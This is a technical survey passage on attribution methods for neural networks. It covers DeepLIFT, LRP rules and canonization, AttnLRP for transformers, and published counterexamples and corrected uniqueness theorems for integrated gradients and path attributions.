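1. The input of the first ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The second ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1.
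2. The partial derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor. Both factors are 1, so both partial derivatives are 1.
3. x₁ gets 2 × ½ × 1 = 1, and x₂ gets 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

The attributions add up to 2, but the output is 1. Each factor gets credit for the whole product because the calculation uses the other factor's final value. Integrated gradients instead follows the line (2t, t), where h is zero until t = ½. It credits x₁ with 2 ∫ t dt = 0.75 and x₂ with ∫ (2t − 1) dt = 0.25, with both integrals running from ½ to 1.

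The proof that DeepLIFT is complete covers only networks of weighted sums and single-input nonlinearities. Extending it to LSTMs and transformers, which also multiply activations together, requires a rule for products.

### Moving relevance to pixels that have no influence

For f and g, the two sets of attributions differ by only half a unit per feature. The difference can be far larger under another LRP rule, the z-plus rule, which is popular for images because it produces clean maps. It ignores negative contributions and divides each unit's relevance among the positive ones:

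Rᵢ = Σⱼ ([aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺) · Rⱼ,

where [v]⁺ is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each photograph its own classifier, connected only to that photograph. An attribution for one classifier should therefore be zero outside its own photograph.

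They then inserted an extra layer just before the classifier. Most of its units copy the features of the relevant photograph. One additional unit sums the activity from the other three photographs, and another computes the negative of that sum. Both feed into the classifier with equal weights, so they cancel and the function is unchanged. The z-plus rule counts only the positive one, so nearly all the relevance moved to the three photographs that had no influence on the output.

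A small version shows the mechanism. Let a = 1 be a feature that matters and d = 1 a feature that does not, and let the network compute

y = a + 99d − 99d,

with separate units for the last two terms. The output is 1. The positive contributions are 1 and 99, so the z-plus rule assigns 0.01 to a and 0.99 to d. With the simpler network y = a, it assigns everything to a. The epsilon rule gives d a relevance of 99 through one unit and −99 through the other, which cancel.

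The z-plus rule therefore also violates the dummy axiom, since it gives d credit for a function that does not depend on d. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a pair of large cancelling terms by chance. The construction matters more if the person who supplies the network wants to control its explanation.

Rao and colleagues also tested the same LRP configuration, which uses the z-plus rule in most convolutional layers, on the unaltered networks. They gave the whole grid to a single ordinary classifier and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of the right class. LRP outperformed the other methods when all of them computed attributions at the input pixels.

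The result depended on the rule, though. The gamma rule has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive contributions. At γ = 0 it is the epsilon rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule. Pixel-level results were poor for values up to 0.01 and good for larger ones. So suppressing negative contributions causes both the clean maps and the vulnerability.

### The same map for different classes

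A method violates implementation invariance when it gives different attributions for the same function. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most modified backward methods have the opposite fault of giving the same attributions for different functions.

In one example, a photograph shows a cat and a dog. The z-plus map of the pixels behind the "Persian cat" score was almost identical to the one for the "King Charles Spaniel" score.

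The cause is the repeated multiplication of non-negative numbers. Under the z-plus rule, each layer splits relevance in fixed, non-negative proportions that depend on the image but not on the class. Suppose that each layer has two units, and that in every layer the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another with all of it on the second:

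| Layers passed | Class that starts at (1, 0) | Class that starts at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

The gap shrinks to 30% of its previous size with every layer, reaching about 0.000006 after ten layers. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices always behaves this way, so the result at the bottom has the same proportions whatever enters at the top. The last layers therefore have almost no influence on the map, even though they determine which class the network chooses.

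They confirmed this on two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 photographs. In one test they replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the map changed. In another they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. DeepLIFT passed, but deconvolution, guided backpropagation, the common LRP rules that favour positive contributions and several related methods failed.

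DeepLIFT escapes because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other on the way down. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. The basic LRP rule also passed, but they classify it as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input in these networks. (Their notation absorbs the biases into the weights, as in the epsilon rule above.)

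Some practitioners use the basic rule in the last layers and rules that favour positive contributions in the earlier ones. On VGG-16, this combination made the map sensitive to the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that it mostly strengthened or weakened whole regions without changing the details inside them. On ResNet-50, it did not solve the problem.

### Canonization

Researchers who work on LRP accept that it breaks implementation invariance. In 2019 Montavon, one of its developers, applied it to two implementations of the same function and got very different relevance scores. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues cite this demonstration in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They describe LRP as an account of the messages that pass between units, which naturally depends on how the units are connected. They address this with canonization, which means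 rewriting the network into a standard form with the same function before applying LRP.

The main target is batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each quantity to make training more stable. After training, it only subtracts a constant, multiplies by another and adds a third, so a neighbouring weighted sum can absorb it. If the weighted sum has weight w and bias b, and the normalization layer then subtracts μ, multiplies by s and adds c, the merged layer has

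new weight = s · w, new bias = s · (b − μ) + c.

Merging a normalization layer into the next layer can change an LRP map a great deal. Suppose two units have activities 3 and 1, and a normalization layer subtracts 1 from the first and 2 from the second. The next unit adds the results, 2 and −1, to get 1. The z-plus rule gives all the relevance to the first unit, because the second contribution is negative. After merging, the next unit computes 3 + 1 − 3, where −3 is the bias. Both units now contribute positively, so they get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

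Pahde and colleagues measured the effect for three rule-based methods on four image classifiers. For one measure, they blurred regions of the image in order of relevance and recorded how far the class's score fell. They treated a larger fall as a sign of a more faithful explanation.

| Network | Excitation Backprop, before → after | LRP-α2β1, before → after | LRP-ε+, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
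| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 |

Excitation Backprop is equivalent to the z-plus rule. LRP-α2β1 weights positive contributions twice as heavily as negative ones, and LRP-ε+ combines the epsilon and z-plus rules. The scores improved in eight of the twelve cases, stayed the same in three and got worse in one.

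Each pair of scores compares two versions of the same function, so the difference between them also shows how much implementation matters in trained networks. In ResNet-18 the average score hardly changes. In DenseNet-121, whose layers have many more connections between them, rewriting the network doubles the score of one method. However, canonization did not make the maps more specific to a class. On VGG-16, Excitation Backprop still gave nearly the same map for a random class as for the right one. Pahde and colleagues advise caution with that test, because maps that focus better on an object will also overlap more. Their caution is reasonable for photographs of a single object, but it does not explain the result for the cat and the dog.

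Canonization as practised also falls well short of implementation invariance. Merging adjacent linear layers would undo Rao and colleagues' construction, because the two extra units would cancel. But the construction would survive if it used two identical units, each followed by a ReLU, with weights of 99 and −99. The networks f and g also have a ReLU between their weighted sums, so canonization has nothing to merge, and LRP without a share for biases still gives them different attributions.

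### Products in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rely on a mechanism called attention. For each word, the network multiplies a list of numbers called a query by the keys of the other words to compare them. A softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses them to average a third set of numbers, the values. The standard LRP rules were not designed for the softmax or for the two multiplications, of queries by keys and of weights by values.

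Achtibat and colleagues derived new rules for these steps and called the method AttnLRP. Their rule for products gives half of the relevance to each factor, which avoids the double counting in Ancona and colleagues' example. They tested AttnLRP on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on image transformers. They report that it was more faithful than all the alternatives, including integrated gradients. It needs about as much computation as a single backward pass.

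They also used it to find which internal units mattered for a prediction. By switching off one unit and activating others, they changed a language model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store".

But equal splitting breaks implementation invariance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the function x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

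- (x₁x₂)x₃: the first split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the pair x₁x₂, which then splits its 12 equally. The attributions are (6, 6, 12).
- x₁(x₂x₃): the first split gives 12 to x₁, and x₂ and x₃ share the rest. The attributions are (12, 6, 6).

Both results are complete. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (8, 8, 8) in either case.

The same thing happens in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, where the network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. You and colleagues built both versions for small images of digits and found that the attributions did not fully match. The softmax in standard attention prevents this reordering, so the example does not apply there directly. You and colleagues say only that standard attention may have the same problem.

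They also compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. They measured how closely each method matched leave-one-out scores, which are the changes in the output of the language model BERT when one word is removed from a film review. CP-LRP matched them better, mainly because of how it treats the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete words in order of relevance.

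The ranking of the two variants therefore depends on the test, and neither test shows which is better. Leave-one-out scores, for example, are not complete, because for x₁x₂x₃ they add up to 72.

### Whether an explanation should ignore the implementation

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) argues that without implementation invariance, attributions may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure instead of its decision surface, the boundary between inputs that get different decisions.

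Whether those details matter depends on the question. DeepLIFT's numbers for g, for example, have an exact meaning. The Rescale multiplier is a ReLU's average slope, so the rule in effect applies integrated gradients to each unit separately. It moves each unit's inputs along their own straight line and then chains the results together.

In g, the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − 1) and ReLU(x₂) start at (0, 0) and end at (2, 1). The straight line between those points gives them attributions of 2 and −1, which DeepLIFT passes on to x₁ and x₂. But if the features themselves move in a straight line, the hidden units follow a bent path, which gives them attributions of 1.5 and −0.5.

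The attribution (2, −1) is reasonable as a statement about g's hidden units. It need not match the attribution for f, because f has no unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − 1). An account of the internal computation has to distinguish the two networks, and a method that ignored network structure could not have found the units that Achtibat and colleagues switched on and off. Such an account can still use path methods. An engineer can treat a hidden layer as the input and apply integrated gradients from there, as Rao and colleagues did at several depths. The result depends on what that layer represents, but not on how the later layers compute the output from it.

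People mostly use LRP and DeepLIFT maps, though, to learn which inputs mattered, such as which pixels or words. For that purpose, two networks that agree on every possible input should not get different maps. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ were entries on a loan application, equal splitting would attribute the score mainly to the third entry under one grouping of the multiplications and mainly to the first under the other, even though both versions would give every applicant the same score.

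## Counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, 2021 and 2022

Both uniqueness claims of 2017 are false as stated. Lerma and Lucas refuted Theorem 1, the claim that integrated gradients is the only symmetry-preserving path method. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted Proposition 2, the claim that only path methods satisfy all of implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.

### The flaw in the proof of Theorem 1

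The 2017 proof needs a symmetric function that changes only while x₁ is ahead of x₂, between a moment when both equal a and a later one when both equal b. Sundararajan and colleagues define this function f as

- 0 if the smaller of x₁ and x₂ is at most a,
- (b − a)² if the larger is at least b,
- (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a) otherwise.

Lerma and Lucas point out that the first two conditions overlap when x₁ is at least b and x₂ is at most a, so f has two values there. The path can pass through such a point. For example, if x₁ reaches 1 before x₂ leaves 0, then a = 0 and b = 1, and f is both 0 and 1 at the corner (1, 0).

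Giving one condition priority does not help, because f would then jump from 0 to 1 at the corner of this path. The relevant partial derivatives are zero on the rest of the path, so neither feature would get any credit, but the proof requires them to get unequal credit.

The repaired proof replaces f with c(x₁)c(x₂), the product of the two ramps described above with Theorem 1. This product is continuous, and it is well defined because it equals (b − a) · 0 = 0 in the disputed region.

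The version that Lerma and Lucas printed needs two small corrections. They define u and v as the times when the period starts and ends, but then use them as the feature values where the ramp begins and ends. They also give the ramp a final value of v instead of v − u, so with u = 0.2 and v = 0.6, it would climb to 0.4 and then jump to 0.6.

Both printed proofs also have a gap in the last step, where the lagging feature is said to get more credit because its partial derivative is larger throughout the period. But a feature's credit builds up at a rate equal to its partial derivative times its speed, and the leading feature may be moving while the other is still. One example is F = x₁x₂ with the path made of straight pieces from (0, 0) through (½, ¼) and (1, ¼) to (1, 1). On the middle piece, x₁ gets ⅛ and x₂ gets nothing, although x₁ is ahead.

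Comparing the areas under and above the path avoids the problem. Here they give x₁ a total of 3/16 and x₂ 13/16. In general, the two credits differ by twice the area between the path and the diagonal, which is nonzero if a monotone path leaves the diagonal and stays on one side until it returns.

Lerma and Lucas assume that the path is strictly monotone. Without some such condition the result fails even between (0, 0) and (1, 1), as the following path shows:

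(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1).

The path raises x₁ and then x₂, goes back down the diagonal, and then raises x₂ before x₁. Its attributions are therefore the sum of the two one-at-a-time attributions minus those of integrated gradients (IG), which equals twice the Shapley-Shubik attribution minus IG. Shapley-Shubik and IG both preserve symmetry, so this path does too. For x₁²x₂ it gives 2 · (½, ½) − (⅔, ⅓) = (⅓, ⅔), the reverse of what IG gives.

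### What symmetry leaves open

Even for monotone paths, the repaired proof shows only that features with the same baseline value and the same input value must stay equal along the path. If the baseline is all zeros and the input's features all have different values, symmetry does not rule out any path.

Lerma and Lucas use this freedom to build a curved path from p = (p₁, p₂) to q = (q₁, q₂). Each feature follows

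γᵢ(t) = pᵢ + t(qᵢ − pᵢ) + t(t − 1) · K · sign(qᵢ − pᵢ),

where K = (p₁ − p₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)², and the sign is 1, −1 or 0. If the features have equal baseline values and equal input values, then K = 0 and the path is the straight line, as symmetry requires. Otherwise the path generally bends.

They state that the sign factor makes the path monotone, which is true only if K is no larger than the distance each moving feature travels. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), K is 4 and the path is (4t² − 3t, 4t² − t), so x₁ falls to about −0.56 before rising to 1, and x₂ also dips below zero. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), K is 0.25 and the path is monotone. For the function x₁x₂, this path gives attributions of about (0.229, 0.271), while IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

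A different formula avoids the slip. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let feature i follow

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

which never reverses direction. Features with the same two endpoints still move together, so the method preserves symmetry. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3) the path is (t, 3t⁹), on which x₂ lags behind x₁ until t is about 0.87. For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, this path gives about (0.13, 0.87). IG gives (1, 0), so a monotone path that satisfies the symmetry axiom can move most of the credit to the other feature.

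Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom that applies to features with different values. If F is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline must swap their attributions. This axiom still does not single out the straight line. Their counterexample goes from (1, 0) to (2, 1) through the corner (2, 0), and from (0, 1) to (1, 2) through the mirror-image corner (0, 2). It is straight between all other pairs of points. For x₁x₂ it gives (0, 2) in the first case and (2, 0) in the second, so the attributions swap as required, but they differ from IG's, which are (½, 1½) and (1½, ½). Their curved path above already satisfies the stronger axiom, because each feature's motion depends only on its own two endpoints.

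Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and see no reason to replace the straight line, which they consider the simplest path that works. This is a reasonable defence of integrated gradients, but it rests on simplicity, which Sundararajan and colleagues had already offered as a separate reason in 2017. Theorem 1 was supposed to provide a reason beyond simplicity.

### Paths that turn back

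Proposition 2 borrows Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues compare the theorem's setting with that of an image classifier:

| | Friedman's theorem | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output fall as a feature rises? | No | Yes |
| Can an attribution be negative? | No | Yes |
| Smoothness | Continuously differentiable | Continuous |
| Baseline | Zero | Any image |

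The difference in baselines does not matter, but the differences in the first two rows make Proposition 2 false. Friedman did not list non-negative shares as an axiom because his definition of a cost-sharing method already required them. This requirement cannot carry over to networks unchanged, because if F = −x₁ and x₁ goes from 0 to 1, completeness and dummy require x₁ to get −1. Without the requirement, however, the four axioms do not exclude a path on which a feature moves away from its baseline value and comes back.

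Sun and Sundararajan had used a suitable replacement in 2011, conditional nonnegativity, but the 2017 list contains nothing of the kind.

The counterexample of Lundstrom and colleagues is a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) that goes by way of (0, 1) and (1, 1). For F = x₁x₂, the credits are as follows:

1. x₂ rises from 0 to 1 while x₁ is 0. The output stays at 0 and nobody gets credit.
2. x₁ rises from 0 to 1 while x₂ is 1. The output rises to 1, so x₁ gets 1.
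3. x₂ returns to 0 while x₁ is 1. The output falls to 0, so x₂ gets −1.

The result is (1, −1). A monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) cannot move x₂, so it gives (0, 0), as does any average of such paths. No ensemble of monotone paths can therefore reproduce the detour's result. Like every path attribution, the detour method satisfies the four axioms, but few people would want to use it, because it attributes a change to x₂ even though x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline.

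The same detour breaks sensitivity(a). Let F = x₁x₂ − x₁, which is 0 at (0, 0) and −1 at (1, 0). Only x₁ differs between the two points, so sensitivity(a) requires it to get a nonzero attribution. But x₂ is 1 while x₁ rises, so F = x₁ − x₁ = 0 and x₁ gets zero attribution. The output then falls from 0 to −1 as x₂ returns to 0, and x₂ gets the entire −1. The attributions (0, −1) are complete, but they assign the whole change in output to x₂, which has the same value at both points.

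The 2017 statement that all path methods satisfy sensitivity(a) is therefore true only of monotone paths, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out.

At least one of the 2017 claims fails whether or not paths must be monotone. The paper describes its paths as moving monotonically from baseline to input, but its formal definition omits this condition. If paths must be monotone, the detour refutes Proposition 2. If they need not be, the statement about sensitivity(a) is false, and Theorem 1 fails even for features with equal endpoints, because of the path that goes up twice and down once.

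### Two more claims from 2020

Two 2020 papers co-authored by Sundararajan applied cost-sharing theorems to attribution in much the same way. Both added affine scale invariance (ASI), which requires attributions to stay the same when units change.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), state that path methods are the only ones that satisfy dummy, linearity, ASI and completeness. For a path method, ASI means that the path keeps its shape: if the box between baseline and input stretches, the path stretches with it. But that shape can contain a loop. Lundstrom and colleagues take a path that goes once around the unit square,

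(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0),

and then straight to (1, 1). They stretch it to fit every other pair of points. For x₁x₂², the loop contributes (−1, 1) and the straight piece (⅓, ⅔), for a total of (−⅔, 5/3). On this square the function never falls when a feature rises, so a monotone path could not give x₁ a negative attribution, and neither could an average of monotone paths.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried to reduce attribution to cost sharing. Any function with bounded derivatives is the difference of two functions that never decrease. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, −x² equals (2x − x²) − 2x. They argued that any method with linearity and ASI therefore computes the difference between two sets of cost shares, which would let them apply a cost-sharing theorem. They concluded that integrated gradients is the only such method that also satisfies dummy, symmetry and proportionality,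 the counterpart of average-cost pricing.

The reduction fails because linearity and ASI do not require a method to give non-negative shares when the function never decreases. Lundstrom and colleagues show this with a rule for a single feature that assigns it F(x′) − F(x), the change in output with its sign reversed. The rule satisfies linearity and ASI, but if F(x) = x and x goes from 0 to 1, it gives −1. For functions that never decrease, the rule gives only zero or negative numbers, so the only valid cost share it can produce is 0, and the difference between two shares of 0 cannot be −1.

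This rule violates completeness, but requiring completeness would not fix the argument. Attribution along the looping path satisfies completeness, linearity and scale invariance, yet it still gives a negative share of x₁x₂², so theorems about cost-sharing methods do not apply to it either.

### Do all methods come from paths?

Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance are exactly the ensembles of paths, monotone or not, in which the paths between two given points have lengths below some fixed bound.

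Without the bound, an average attribution could be infinite, because each clockwise loop around the unit square adds (1, −1) to the attributions for the function x₁x₂. If an ensemble makes 2 loops with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on, each case adds 1 to the average attribution of x₁, which is therefore infinite.

They also proved a lemma that gives the conjecture some support. For smooth functions, linearity and dummy imply that feature i's attribution depends on F only through ∂F/∂xᵢ. If F and G have the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ, then F − G does not depend on xᵢ. By dummy, the attribution to xᵢ for F − G is therefore zero, so by linearity its attributions for F and G are equal.

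But under the lemma, the attribution can also depend on the rate at which ∂F/∂xᵢ changes from one point to the next, not just on an average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along paths. This makes the conjecture false for smooth networks.

A counterexample starts from integrated gradients. It adds the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ at the fixed point (0, 0) to the attribution of x₁, and subtracts the same number from the attribution of x₂. For x₁x₂ the mixed derivative is 1, so at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the new method gives (1.5, −0.5). It satisfies all four axioms:

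- **Completeness:** the two changes cancel.
- **Linearity:** the mixed derivative of aF + bG is a times that of F plus b times that of G.
- **Dummy:** if F does not depend on x₁ or does not depend on x₂, the mixed derivative is zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** the mixed derivative is a property of the function.

No ensemble of paths of bounded length gives these attributions. Consider

F = sin(kx₁) sin(kx₂) / k,

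which for large k is a shallow, rapid ripple. Its partial derivative with respect to x₁ is cos(kx₁) sin(kx₂), which always lies between −1 and 1, and the same goes for x₂. A path of length L therefore cannot give either feature more than L, and an average of such paths cannot either. The mixed derivative at (0, 0), however, is k. For k = 100, the new method gives about (100, −100) at (1, 1), although the output changes by less than 0.003. Whatever the bound on path length, a large enough k exceeds it.

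The sine is convenient but not essential. Softplus, s(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. The small softplus network

[s(kx₁ + kx₂) − s(kx₁ − kx₂)] / (2k)

has partial derivatives no larger than 1 in size and a mixed derivative of k/4 at (0, 0).

The new method is still a limit of path methods. A clockwise loop around a small square with side h and a corner at (0, 0) attributes about h² times the mixed derivative to x₁. Repeating the loop 1/h² times attributes about the full mixed derivative to x₁, but the total length of the loops is 4/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. For h = 0.01, the path makes 10,000 loops with a total length of 400.

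ReLU networks need a different adjustment, since a mixed derivative may not exist at a corner. Let r be the rate at which the output starts to rise from (0, 0) when both features increase at speed 1, minus the sum of the rates when each increases alone. This is zero for a smooth function and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the minimum of x₁ and x₂. Adding r to IG's attribution for x₁ and subtracting r from its attribution for x₂ preserves the four axioms, for the same reasons as before.

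This method agrees with IG on every smooth function, but for the minimum function at (1, 3) it gives (2, −1) where IG gives (1, 0). An ensemble of bounded paths cannot differ from IG in this way, because smooth functions can approximate the minimum function, along with its slopes everywhere off the diagonal. An ensemble that matches IG on all smooth functions must therefore also match it on the minimum function, if its attribution exists there.

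Later work has mostly avoided the conjecture. In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accepted both sets of counterexamples and turned to additional axioms. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, once a path has been chosen, the path integral is the only rule that satisfies the paper's axioms. Those axioms already assume that the attribution comes from a path, so the theorem has no bearing on whether other methods exist. The original claim still appears in places, such as the online post *Interpretability*, which applies integrated gradients between a network's layers and cites Friedman for the statement that any method satisfying the first four of its axioms must be a path attribution.

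### Kinks in the function

The remaining difference in the table, smoothness, affects even the claim that integrated gradients is complete. For ReLU networks, completeness rests on the Lipschitz version of the gradient theorem by Lerma and Lucas. If F is Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of a smooth path γ, then

∫ ∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t) dt = F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)),

where t runs from 0 to 1. The proof has three steps:

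1. A smooth path has bounded speed, and F changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The output F(γ(t)) is therefore a Lipschitz function of t.
2. For a Lipschitz function of one variable, integrating the derivative recovers the total change. Cantor's staircase escapes this rule because it becomes arbitrarily steep.
3. Wherever F is differentiable, the chain rule splits the derivative of F(γ(t)) into one term per feature, and these terms integrate to the attributions.

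The condition on the path is a separate requirement because a Lipschitz function can be non-differentiable along an entire line. Rademacher's theorem guarantees differentiability only at almost every point of the space, and a line has zero area in the plane. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is not differentiable anywhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

IG has no value there, but software returns an answer anyway. The common deep-learning libraries set the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, and the result then depends on how the network is written. The following three networks have a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1):

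| Network | Function | Computed attributions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | max(x₁, x₂) | (0, 1) |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ | max(x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂ | x₁ | (0, 1) |

In the first two rows, two networks that compute the same function get opposite attributions. The third row is a worse failure because the function is x₁, which has no kink, and the correct attribution is (1, 0), yet the software attributes everything to the dummy variable x₂. Integrated gradients can therefore violate implementation invariance and the dummy axiom when computed in software, even though the formula satisfies both.

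Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output. All three rows pass this check. The inputs to the ReLUs stay at 0 along the whole line, so the slope the software uses at 0 doesn't affect the total.

The problem requires exact ties, and for a fixed baseline the affected inputs have zero volume in the input space. Trained weights also rarely cancel exactly. But a unit that takes the maximum of two pixels has a tie whenever they are equally bright, and with a black baseline the tie holds along the whole line from baseline to input.

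Attributions are well defined for inputs near a kink but can change abruptly. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x₁ − x₂| with a baseline of (0, 0). IG gives (−1, 1.001) at (1, 1.001) and (1, −0.999) at (1, 0.999). The output is 0.001 at both points, but a change of 0.002 in one feature reverses the signs of both attributions.

They also prove that this cannot happen if the gradient itself is Lipschitz. Let M be the largest absolute value of ∂F/∂xᵢ, L the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and w the width of feature i's range. Moving the input by a distance d changes feature i's attribution by at most (M + wL/2) · d. A sharp bend in a smooth network makes L large, so the bound is weak where a ReLU network would have a kink.

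Smoothing the network may also define attributions on the kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, which approaches the ReLU as α grows. They prove that the attributions of the smoothed network approach those of the original if almost none of the line's length lies on kinks. Their theorem does not cover max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, where smoothing the first network in the table gives (½, ½) for every α because the smoothed ReLU has slope ½ at 0.

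That answer also depends on the implementation. Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ also equals the maximum of x₁ and x₂. After smoothing, the inner unit has slope ½ and outputs (ln 2)/α. At that input, the outer unit has slope ⅔, so the attributions are (⅓, ⅔). Haimanko's rule from cost sharing gives (½, ½) for every network that computes the maximum, because it uses only the function's slopes on either side of the kink.

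## Corrected uniqueness theorems, 2022 to 2026

Each counterexample to the 2017 proposition about path methods gives a feature negative credit in a case where no monotone path could. In 2022, Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the proposition by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity (NDP), that forbids this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then looked for axioms that narrow the remaining methods down to integrated gradients (IG). In 2025 they published four sets of axioms, each with its own uniqueness theorem.

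### Non-decreasing positivity

NDP requires that no attribution be negative if the function is non-decreasing from baseline to input. A function is non-decreasing in this sense if moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output, as long as every feature stays between its baseline value and its input value.

This is the counterpart of non-negative cost shares, but it still allows negative credit for a function such as −x₁.

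The detour from (0, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) breaks NDP. Only x₁ differs between the endpoints, so the box is the line segment between them, where x₂ = 0. The function x₁x₂ is zero along this segment and therefore never decreases, yet the detour gives x₂ a credit of −1. NDP also rules out the method that adds a mixed derivative to IG, because it gives x₂ a credit of −0.5 for x₁x₂ at (1, 1).

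Lundstrom and colleagues add non-decreasing positivity (NDP) to the axioms and prove that, for continuously differentiable functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. All the methods considered are implementation invariant because they use only the function, the input and the baseline.

The shorter half of the proof assumes that the function never falls as features move towards their input values. No step of a monotone path then gives negative credit, so an average of such paths doesn't either.

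The other half reduces the problem to Friedman's theorem on cost sharing. The function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 0) illustrates the reduction.

1. **Ignore everything outside the box.** If G and H agree inside the box, then G − H and H − G are both zero there, so neither function ever falls. By NDP, neither gets a negative attribution. By linearity, their attributions are opposites, so they must be zero, and G and H get the same attributions.
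2. **Shift and reflect.** Measure how far each feature has moved from its baseline value, so y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 1 − x₂. The function becomes y₁(1 − y₂) = y₁ − y₁y₂, and the problem now runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the output at the baseline were not zero, the proof would subtract it here.
3. **Add a linear term.** The new function falls as y₂ rises, but its slope is never below −1. Adding y₂ gives y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂, which never falls inside the box. A large enough linear term always exists, because a continuously differentiable function has bounded slopes on a box.
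4. **Apply Friedman's theorem.** NDP guarantees non-negative shares for the new function, so the method must divide it by averaging over monotone paths. IG, for example, puts all the weight on the diagonal and gives (½, ½).
5. **Subtract the linear term.** By dummy and completeness, the added y₂ gets (0, 1), and it gets the same on every monotone path. Subtracting leaves (½, −½) for IG.

Direct calculation gives the same result. On the line (t, 1 − t), x₁ gets ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = ½ and x₂ gets −∫₀¹ t dt = −½.

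NDP also repairs the two uniqueness claims from 2020. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi tried to reduce attribution to cost sharing, and NDP guarantees that both sets of shares in their reduction are non-negative.

### The extension to ReLU networks

Lundstrom and colleagues extend the theorem to networks with finitely many layers, each made of ReLUs, maxima or analytic functions. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near every point, as weighted sums and sigmoids do. Such a network is analytic everywhere except at its kinks, which have zero volume.

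The extension requires that almost every path in the ensemble, as measured by the ensemble's weights, spend no time on a kink. Under this condition, if the method gives the network an attribution, it is the ensemble's average, with the same weights as for smooth functions.

The proof approximates the network's slope in feature i from below with smooth functions. The network minus its approximation therefore never decreases as feature i increases, so NDP and the other axioms imply that feature i's attribution is at least as large for the network as for the approximation. Approximating from above gives the opposite inequality, and the two bounds converge to the same value.

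Whether the condition holds depends on the ensemble as well as the network. For max(x₁, x₂) from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line lies on the kink. The two paths that move one feature at a time touch the kink only at their ends, so Shapley-Shubik gives (½, ½). Taken literally, the condition also excludes paths along the faces of the box, including the Shapley-Shubik paths. Treating the network as a function on a slightly larger box avoids this.

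The theorem still allows infinitely many methods, including IG, Shapley-Shubik and serial cost sharing. Each of the four 2025 characterizations includes one or two axioms that rule out every method except IG.

### Single paths: symmetry and changes of unit

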